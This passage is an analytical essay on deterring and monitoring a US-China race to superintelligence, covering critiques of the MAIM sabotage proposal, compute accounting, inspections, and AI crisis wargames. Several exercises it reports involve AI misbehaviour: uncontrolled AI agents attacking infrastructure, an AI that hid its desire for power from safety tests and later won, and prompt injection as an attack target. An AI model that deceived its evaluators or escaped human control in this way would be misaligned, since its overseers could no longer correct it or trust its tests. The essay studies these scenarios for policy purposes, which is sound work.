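Arnold objects that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and DeepSeek-R1 is some evidence of this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that governments would be just as badly informed without MAIM.

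This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM causes the problem. But a government with poor information can be wrong for a while without serious harm if it has no plan to attack. Under MAIM, governments would prepare attacks and make sure their rivals knew about them, which would make a mistaken estimate more dangerous unless the inspections that MAIM's defenders hope for were in place first.

The defenders argue more convincingly that large projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. A rival could therefore probably find the main sites but, as with the chip counts discussed earlier, would know much less about what the developers had achieved there.

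Arnold also thinks progress could be too fast to detect. A developer might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Each government would know this and might attack early for fear that the other was about to. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

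Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence would most plausibly come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, and that this would take months to years by most projections. Delaney adds that AI progress has been fairly steady, so a sudden jump would be surprising. Delaney also argues that China may notice too late if progress is too fast, but that slow progress may never give the United States a decisive lead, so China would have less reason to attack.

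METR's study of Anthropic gives each side some support. The acceleration it found was gradual enough for a rival to notice in principle, but even with access to internal data, METR could only roughly estimate its size. A foreign government would need time to collect such evidence, debate it and decide what to do. If a recursion took six months, and analysts needed four to become confident it was under way, their government would have two months left to negotiate or attack.

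Arnold's third objection is that development is too dispersed to follow. At least a dozen American companies are building leading models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries. Delaney answers that most of the computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that spreading it out would take time and money. That is a good reason to expect dispersal to be slow, but a developer that expected sabotage would have a strong incentive to start dispersing. MAIM could therefore gradually make AI projects harder to watch.

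Finally, Arnold warns that the spying itself could provoke a crisis. An agent who copies a developer's test results to judge its progress may also copy the methods that produced them. A government might also try to avoid sabotage by spreading false reports that understate its AI's abilities. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. Spying on AI therefore adds less provocation, but this does not help a government tell whether a spy wanted to check its progress or steal its work.

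Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might advise American companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe their progress and would have less need for missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A company would struggle to let Chinese intelligence into its systems while keeping everyone else out.

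### Red lines that nobody can see

A deterrent threat usually needs a red line, an act that triggers the response. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest intelligence recursion as the red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that rivals could not monitor this line and that waiting for a recursion would leave almost no margin for error.

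Developers hand over research to AI systems gradually, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants a little at a time. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could do such research, is also difficult, since a foreign government would have to judge from outside what a model can do. Training a model to write software may unintentionally make it better at AI research, and even its developer often cannot predict by how much. Further training and better tools can improve it again after the first tests.

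MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. A government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as a rival's ordinary industry, until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI considers this close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that Russian pilots flying near NATO countries do not know exactly what would get them shot down. A government can be vague about how it would respond to these acts because they are obvious once they happen, but it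 might not notice a recursion.

They add that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This fits badly with the original proposal, which recommends cyberattacks partly because they leave few signs. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for a software fault and restart the run. Open sabotage would be a clearer warning but more likely to provoke retaliation.

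MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which governments could observe far more easily. But this limit would also delay many useful applications, because states would forbid the computing power needed for advanced AI and not just its most dangerous use.

### Whether the threat would work with good intelligence

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised doubts about MAIM that better observation would only partly resolve. Mazarr repeats their main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and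 that there is no obvious threshold for doing so. The two sides would watch each other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The three also argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to finish first. MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it, and notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but it also says deterrence would slow progress rather than halt it permanently, and it warns of military escalation.

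Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project. The rival would have to spend money protecting it, which would leave less for research. It might also choose less risky methods if its opponents had specifically threatened to punish recursion. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other governments would learn something about its aims. All of this is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that fear of sabotage will keep states from seeking superintelligence.

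Mazarr's deeper objection is to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Each superpower kept the peace by staying able to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM makes striking first a normal part of the relationship. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

A government with missiles that can survive an attack does not have to estimate how its rival's research is going, because it can wait to retaliate until it has seen bombs explode on its territory. Under MAIM, a government has to act on an estimate of something that has not happened yet, and the Cold War record of such estimates is poor.

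Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would keep up with each other's progress, make their infrastructure harder to disable and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes discouraging conflict through resilience. Both plans contradict MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. They depend less than MAIM on accurate intelligence, because a country that can absorb an attack has less reason to fear what it has failed to detect.

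Mazarr's confidence rests partly on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the others. If so, governments would have time to correct mistakes, although gradual progress would also make MIRI's salami-slicing problem worse. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still act rashly.

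### Four views of what makes the race dangerous

MAIM's critics mostly ask whether governments can see a rival's progress. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a September 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, also covers how much it matters if they cannot. Kreps, Brundage and their fellow contributors disagree about the main source of danger.

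Sarah Kreps thinks there is danger in the long period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell who is close. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers faced repeated crises under deep uncertainty. She concludes that a faster passage to AGI could be safer, provided governments can follow it. AGI might then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret their moves.

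Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments and leading companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. She recognises that a country might gain by hiding its progress while others disclosed theirs. If countries do hide their progress, speed alone does not bring clarity, because a faster race shortens the period of uncertainty but also leaves less time to discover a mistake.

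Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers speed itself the danger. Companies compete by cutting corners on safety, and the leading three say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, but the balance in AI could change within weeks.

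Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The pace that METR measured in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast much better. Kreps wants the uncertain period to be short, but she also wants it to come with a degree of openness that does not yet exist.

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its real capabilities. A state may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to win, or do nothing because it wrongly thinks it can catch up. China, for instance, might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. Mueller adds that fear alone is not enough to start a war, because leaders must also believe an attack will probably leave them better off. He therefore advises the leading country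 to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate.

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared in the previous section, thinks the fear itself is exaggerated. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks or move submarines into large lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

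Fearon concludes that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. His example is North Korea, whose small arsenal protects it from countries with much larger economies. In the strike model, this would greatly reduce L, the loss from letting a rival reach the capability, so a government with poor evidence could wait rather than strike.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but states still have other reasons to fear unseen progress. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could be powerful for a time. He offers no considered view on AI systems that act on their own goals. Half of the case for MAIM is that a rival might lose control of its superintelligence, which nuclear missiles would not deter. Mueller's point also applies, since a leader who has not accepted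 Fearon's reasoning may act on the opposite belief.

### What evidence would help to settle the dispute

Developers' behaviour as they speed up could help decide between Kreps and Brundage. Kreps's case would be stronger if faster progress led companies and governments to publish more test results and describe their training more fully. Longer safety tests during rapid progress would count against Brundage. So far the evidence slightly favours Brundage. As its research accelerated, Anthropic gave METR access but withheld much of the evidence from the public. Other companies may behave differently.

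The best test of Mueller's claim is the record of what leaders believed and did. The missile gap supports both parts of the claim. American leaders' false beliefs about Soviet missiles led to a large build-up, but the United States did not attack, partly because it expected terrible losses in a war. For AI, historians would want to know whether officials planned sabotage after an alarming report, and whether they dropped those plans when the report proved wrong. Such records usually stay secret for decades. MIRI suggests a question that is easier to study now: why have governments not gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage rivals' AI projects? They may not believe superintelligence is close, or they may believe it and fear retaliation.

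Nuclear powers could partly test Fearon's claim through naval exercises in which one team uses AI to find submarines and the other tries to hide them. If the searching team repeatedly succeeded against a well-prepared opponent, his argument would be weaker. But no exercise could test a complete disarming strike, which is one of his reasons for thinking that a cautious leader would not attempt one. Outsiders could also watch what nuclear powers do with their forces. Dispersing warheads, building many more decoys or developing new ways of delivering bombs would show that they had less confidence in their existing deterrent. Fearon mentions that Russia already has a nuclear-powered torpedo that could avoid American missile defences.

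### Why inspections could expose too much

Governments could replace some of this guesswork with inspections. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival would also give away secrets.

Two features of AI make it hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination reveals much more than whether the owner is obeying a treaty. Inspectors who studied an AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn about military weaknesses and valuable commercial methods, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore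 reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

One proposal is for governments to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to use special hardware or carry a digital mark. Long-range missiles provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later put missiles in hardened silos to protect them but kept space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

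The precedent is encouraging but does not solve MAIM's problem. The superpowers put missiles in silos for their own military reasons, while a state hiding a military AI system would have good reason to leave off any identifying mark. More importantly, the project MAIM is most meant to deter could be an ordinary commercial model that a company is using to design its successor. The model might have no military features until someone decided to use it as a weapon.

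### Accounting for computing power

Brundage thinks inspectors could learn a lot from computing power without reading a developer's code. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so if inspectors know how many chips a country has and how it used most of them, they can work out how much computing power is unexplained. Brundage calls this "dark compute", and an agreement would aim to keep it too small for a secret project.

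How small depends on algorithmic efficiency. A simple calculation, which is illustrative and uses invented numbers, gives the time a state would need to finish a forbidden training run with its unexplained chips:

months = F ÷ (d × N × A)

Suppose that a country has 1 million chips and inspectors cannot account for 5 percent of them. A training run that needed 300,000 chip-months when the agreement was signed would take six months on those 50,000 chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same run would take two months. To restore the original six months, inspectors would have to reduce the unaccounted-for share to about 1.7 percent.

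The calculation assumes that the hidden chips can work together efficiently, which would be harder if they were scattered. It also assumes that inspectors know A, which is among developers' most closely guarded secrets. SALT's limits on launchers were easier to maintain because a launcher did not become several times more useful with each engineering advance.

Such accounting would partly escape the dead zone, because inspectors could count chips and add up their hours of use while learning little about the models. To confirm what the chips were doing during those hours, inspectors would need more access, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection would apply again. Brundage himself doubts that outside observers could tell civilian from military work, or permitted from forbidden work. A recursion would be particularly hard to recognise, because thousands of AI systems doing research might use chips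 in much the same way as thousands writing software for customers.

Brundage hopes that special hardware might certify that a model had not changed in certain ways, or that its owner had followed certain rules, without revealing anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect code on site and report only whether the project was creating dangerous new models. They call this speculative, though Hendrycks and Khoja later described early work on verification as promising. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, but the host would fear that it was secretly copying information, and the inspecting government would fear that the host had tampered with it.

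Contributors to the collection also disagree about whether controls on computing power are practical. Brundage describes a highly concentrated supply chain, in which American designers depend on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on equipment from the Netherlands. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks such choke points and cite the success of companies like DeepSeek despite American export controls. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek did more with limited chips but still needed them. Chip counts can therefore set a rough upper limit on what a rival can train, but the limit becomes less informative as algorithms improve and as China makes more of its own chips.

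An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in the United States goes further and calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI. A chip is not a weapon, as the essay says, but a limit on chips can be useful without measuring military power exactly. It only has to slow a secret attempt at superintelligence enough for others to notice, and whether it can do that depends on how fast algorithms improve.

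### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have announced nothing close to such inspections. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

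The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government called it "AI" in its own statement. The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", therefore doesn't show that the governments have agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

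On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that a US-China dialogue on AI had started. Mueller had recommended such talks in 2025 to look for common interests and make both countries more comfortable with the existing situation. The talks could also be a first step towards counting chips, though the September commitments quoted from the two governments include no inspections, limits or exchange of data on computing power.

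The incident channel could be useful sooner. If a large Chinese training run failed during a crisis, Beijing could use it to ask Washington whether the United States was responsible before deciding how to respond. Washington would deny it whether or not American hackers had sabotaged the run, so Chinese engineers would still have to look for evidence of an attack.

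## How AI crisis exercises handle capability that players cannot see

No government is known to have faced a crisis over a rival's imminent AGI, but officials have begun to rehearse one. Exercise designers have to decide how much each team should know about the other side's capability. RAND largely settled this question in its 1964 games by giving players figures for both sides' forces.

### Two Moonshots

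RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, describes their common format. Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and brings together 10 to 16 people. They usually play the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, they discuss courses of action that their "staff" has drafted, and they recommend one to the president. RAND writes the story, which has two turns, in advance and sets it 12 to 18 months in the future. All the players are on the American side, so China appears only in the briefings.

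*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

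Players in the 1964 games knew the enemy's forces but not its aims. Two Moonshots nearly reverses this. Its intelligence reports gave players China's goal, deadline and $200 billion budget, but not whether the money would be enough or how far Chinese developers had already come.

Players therefore had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was technically realistic and whether the American company was right about its own model. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help. It presumably knew its test results, but those could not settle whether the model was AGI, because people define AGI differently. Predd and colleagues found that how much time players thought they had to respond depended on which definition they used.

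Players also disagreed about what would follow if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

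In terms of the strike model described earlier, these players disagreed about L, the loss from letting a rival reach a decisive capability. The scenario did not supply a value for L, so players used their own. The exercise is therefore informative about the range of views in Washington, but two groups given the same intelligence could reach opposite recommendations because their members differed. The published takeaways do not report how many players held each view.

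A designer could easily change what players know, as a small difference between two accounts of the scenario shows. In an article about the series, RAND's Rich Girven writes that China "announces" its moonshot, while the report describes secret intelligence about a decision. A public announcement might be a bluff, like Khrushchev's claims about missile production, and players could reasonably ask why Beijing had made it. Secret intelligence raises other doubts, such as whether the source was in a position to know.

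### Attacks from an unknown source

In Robot Insurgency, the capability is already in use when the exercise begins. A cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world. Only in the second turn, set a week later, do players receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

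RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In every run, players spent part of the first turn discussing who had attacked them, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they needed China's help quickly to secure networks and stop the system from spreading.

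Players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of important infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This is some of the most direct evidence from these exercises that poor information can make officials less cautious. But it comes from what players said in discussion, and Smith and colleagues did not compare these groups with others that knew whether more attacks were coming.

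The second turn could easily give players a misleading lesson about patience. The culprit became clear after a week whatever players had done, so a group that waited lost little and a group that prepared to confront China looked rash. If RAND had written a second turn in which China was the attacker and had used the week to move against Taiwan, the group that waited would have looked negligent, even if the evidence in the first turn had been identical.

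Even if players had traced the attack to China, they would still have had to infer from a single use of the Chinese AI what else it could do and how much of its capability China had revealed.

### Red Kraken and an enemy with known tools

Some designers avoid most of this uncertainty by telling players what the enemy's AI can do. The US Army did this in a May 2026 exercise for executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the scenario was set in 2027, and an adversary was using AI to launch wave after wave of cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could. The organisers wanted to learn how to defend against such an enemy and how much to leave to machines, and arguing about whether the enemy really had this ability would have used up the time.

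On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran an exercise called Red Kraken. Members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in summer 2027, during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese forces were in effect quarantining the island, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces.

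Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five of the targets were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports. The other five involved AI, including false data from sensors and prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads). A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side did.

The lawmakers spread their defences widely in the first move, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. In the second move, they protected the main transport sites but left commercial services exposed, so the agent attacked logistics software and IT suppliers as well as ports. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI software that schedules cargo, corrupting the information Americans would use to make decisions.

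The lawmakers knew the ten kinds of target but not which ones the agent would choose, while the agent chose after seeing their defences. Moving second helps the attacker. Suppose, to use invented numbers, each side has 30 tokens. However the defender arranges them, at least one target will have three or fewer, and an attacker that can see the arrangement is certain to win that target with six tokens. If the defender puts three on every target, the attacker can win five of the ten. An attacker that had to choose without seeing the arrangement could waste tokens on well-defended targets, even with equally good software.

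CSIS concludes that the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The exercise showed that the agent could find gaps in a defence, which is useful, but almost any competent attacker would have looked for them under these rules. To find out whether the agent behaves like Beijing, CSIS would have to compare the agent's choices with those of Chinese players or with real operations that were not in its training material.

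Representative Michael McCaul, one of the lawmakers, already had a precise estimate of the rival's strength. Defense One (2026) quotes him as saying, "We know China is three to five months behind us." His figure was close to CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 that July, but the token rules did not depend on it. If China had been a year behind, or ahead, the lawmakers would have learned this only if CSIS had changed the number of tokens or what a token could do.

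### Secrets that belong to another player

An exercise with several teams can let players keep secrets from each other. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as an unstructured role-playing game and now has more formal rules. Four or more players or teams represent governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, and try to develop "radically transformative AI". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people around a table with cards and dice.

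*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Cyber espionage was widespread, and stealing a rival's finished models or secret algorithms was one of the most common actions in every version of the game. Companies told governments that they took safety seriously but often gave it low priority internally. When players agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

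An exercise in which teams can lie to each other is much closer to the real problem than one that relies on a prepared briefing. A team may underestimate its rival because the rival lied, rather than because the organiser left information out of the briefing. The teams also have to decide what to reveal and what to steal. As Arnold warned in his objections to MAIM, theft improves the thief's capability as well as its knowledge.

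Races in the game often split players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theories of preventive war would predict such attacks. The finding does not show whether uncertainty caused them, because in Fearon's model a declining state attacks even when it has perfect information. To tell whether uncertainty or expected decline caused the attacks, researchers would need to know what the losing bloc believed about the winner's progress when it attacked, and whether that belief was correct.

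The evidence also comes from the memories of the three people who led the games. An independent specialist questioned them in a structured way, which reduces the risk that one person's favourite story shapes the results, but the main findings are given in words like "often" and "typically" instead of counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became significantly more worried about a direct military conflict after running these games. Their experience deserves weight, but they were watching players respond to a game that assumes a race from the start.

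That assumption weakens Axios' description of the project as validating fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe AI. The game can only show how people behave once they are racing, not that a race will happen. One of its stated purposes is also to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks.

The moderator's judgement can matter as much as the players' decisions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 2025 game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another moderator might have decided that an invasion had become less likely because China now depended more on keeping Taiwan's chip factories intact, and the players would then have been responding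 to a different situation.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, also keeps the AI systems' goals secret in its exercise. One participant plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes harmless, dangerous and mixed ones. In one game, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The companies did not know the model's goals even though they had it in their own data centres. During part of the game, the most advanced model was also unreleased and had nearly half of the world's computing power.

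Two versions of the exercise ended in opposite ways. When the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, it negotiated a long pause and the humans won easily. When China had those qualities instead, and other governments and companies behaved as the organisers expected, the AI systems won easily. China had less to offer in negotiations because the United States had more computing power. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to change anyone's mind. Changing these starting assumptions might have changed the ending, even with the same players.

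### What each kind of exercise can teach

| Exercise | Runs | What players knew about the rival or attacker | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China's reported goal, budget and deadline | Whether China could succeed |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | The damage from an attack | The attacker, until the second turn |
| Red Kraken | 1 | The ten kinds of target it could attack | Which targets it would choose |
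| Intelligence Rising | 43 | What rivals disclosed and what spies stole | Secrets that spies had not obtained |
| AI Futures exercise | At least 2 | Roughly who had the most computing power | The AI systems' goals |

An organiser who presents the enemy's capability as a fact can concentrate on the response. The Army could test how quickly its staff and their commercial partners would react to adaptive attacks. Such an exercise provides little evidence of how leaders would behave if they doubted the capability existed.

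Giving players intelligence reports that may be false is a better way to find out what evidence officials would ask for. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess AI at home and abroad, and players in Robot Insurgency wanted faster ways to trace an attack. Both requests are useful because a government could act on them before a crisis. But these exercises have no Chinese team that could plant a false report or respond to an American threat, and RAND writes the second turn before anyone has played the first.

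Games with several teams can produce deception and mutual suspicion, as Intelligence Rising does. A two-player game such as RAND's Breakwater (April 2026) could make it easier to follow what each side believed about the other, because there are fewer people to watch. But when players create the secrets, every game develops differently. If one game ends in war and another in a treaty, the cause could be a successful theft, a persuasive diplomat or an unlucky roll of the dice.

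In all these designs, the organisers decide how dangerous the hidden capability really is, partly by choosing which crises to stage. An exercise about a Chinese project that turns out to be years from success would be less exciting than one about a project that is nearly finished, but most real alarms may be about projects that are years away. Players who attend several exercises could therefore overestimate how often alarms are true.

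A calculation with the poor sensor from the strike model shows how large this effect could be. An alarm raised the probability of danger from 5 percent to only 9.5 percent, too little to justify a strike at moderate stakes. If exercises have taught players to expect that half of all suspected projects are close to success, the same alarm raises that probability to 67 percent, which would be more than enough to justify a strike.

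Designers have to decide what the AI in the story can do, even if players cannot see it. They could draw its capability at random before each run, or write several versions of the second turn and let the players' decisions affect which one they get. They could also tell players afterwards what would have happened in the other versions.

### Few runs and mostly American players

Two Moonshots had six runs and Robot Insurgency had four, which is too few to show how often officials would make a given choice. If 61 percent of similar groups would recommend an option, six out of six groups would still recommend it about one time in 20. With four groups, the same is true of an option that only 47 percent would recommend. Robot Insurgency could therefore produce a unanimous result even if fewer than half of all similar groups would make that choice.

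The groups also differed in makeup. According to Smith and colleagues' report, 50 people took part in Robot Insurgency. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth exercise, which had no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. These changes were a sensible way to improve the discussion, but they would make it hard to interpret comparisons between the groups.

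RAND has much more experience than these two reports suggest. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus, describes ten exercises with 119 participants. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. The purpose of the runs, which Girven describes as preparedness, not prediction, is a bigger obstacle to an experiment than their number. RAND varies the crisis to discover what governments need, but an experiment would have to keep the crisis the same.

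Most of the players have been American, but *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played their country's Cabinet. These exercises add institutions and allied interests that differ from those in the American ones, but they cannot show how the Chinese government would interpret an American move.

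*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis exercise with real Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Better information about capability would not have prevented this misunderstanding, because the two sides disagreed about the meaning of moves they could both see. An American team playing China might never have produced it, which suggests that leaving out Chinese participants is an important omission.

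None of these exercises has compared groups that differed only in what they knew about the rival. Robot Insurgency comes closest to proposing such a comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to analyse the cyberattack quickly and trace its source. If RAND randomly gave this ability to half the groups and kept everything else the same, it could measure the effect of that information.

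### A comparison that would isolate observability

The same approach could test what happens when a rival's AI progress is visible. In the proposed design, every group would play the American government in the same crisis, the discovery of a secret Chinese AI project that might soon be able to disable American military networks. The project would actually be two months from success in one version of the exercise and two years away in the other. The organisers would randomly assign each group to one of three kinds of information.

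- Accurate information: Control tells the group how far away the project is and that the report is reliable.
- Noisy information: the group receives an intelligence report that may be wrong. It warns that the project is close in 60 percent of the games in which this is true, and in 30 percent of those in which it is false.
- No information on progress: the group knows about the project's buildings, chips and electricity, which are the same in both versions of the truth.

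The organisers would keep everything else fixed, including the American models' abilities, the time available and the range of possible responses. China's moves would follow a script at first, so that a brilliant or careless player could not decide the result. The organisers would also divide officials and analysts evenly among the groups receiving each of the three kinds of information.

Before the discussion, each player would privately estimate the chance that the project was close to success and how much harm a Chinese success would do. Researchers could use these answers to separate the effect of the evidence from that of players' beliefs about first-mover advantage, which was not possible in Two Moonshots. After the discussion, the group would choose a response, from talks or more spying to sabotage or a military strike. It would also decide how many weeks to spend on safety tests of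 the next American model, since news of a close rival might make players rush even if it discouraged them from attacking. People who did not know which information a group had received would then classify its decisions.

The organisers would need many more groups than any one scenario has had so far. Suppose that 20 percent of groups with accurate information choose an attack on a project that is two years away, and 50 percent of groups with no information do. A standard approximation for the number of groups needed in each condition is:

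n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance. The formula gives 36 groups per condition, or 108 for all three. With 12 people per group, that is about 1,300 players. If the true difference were 20 percent against 35 percent, the organisers would need about 135 groups per condition. Adding games in which the project really is close would roughly double the total, but without them the experiment would measure mistaken attacks and miss the cases where players overlook a real danger.

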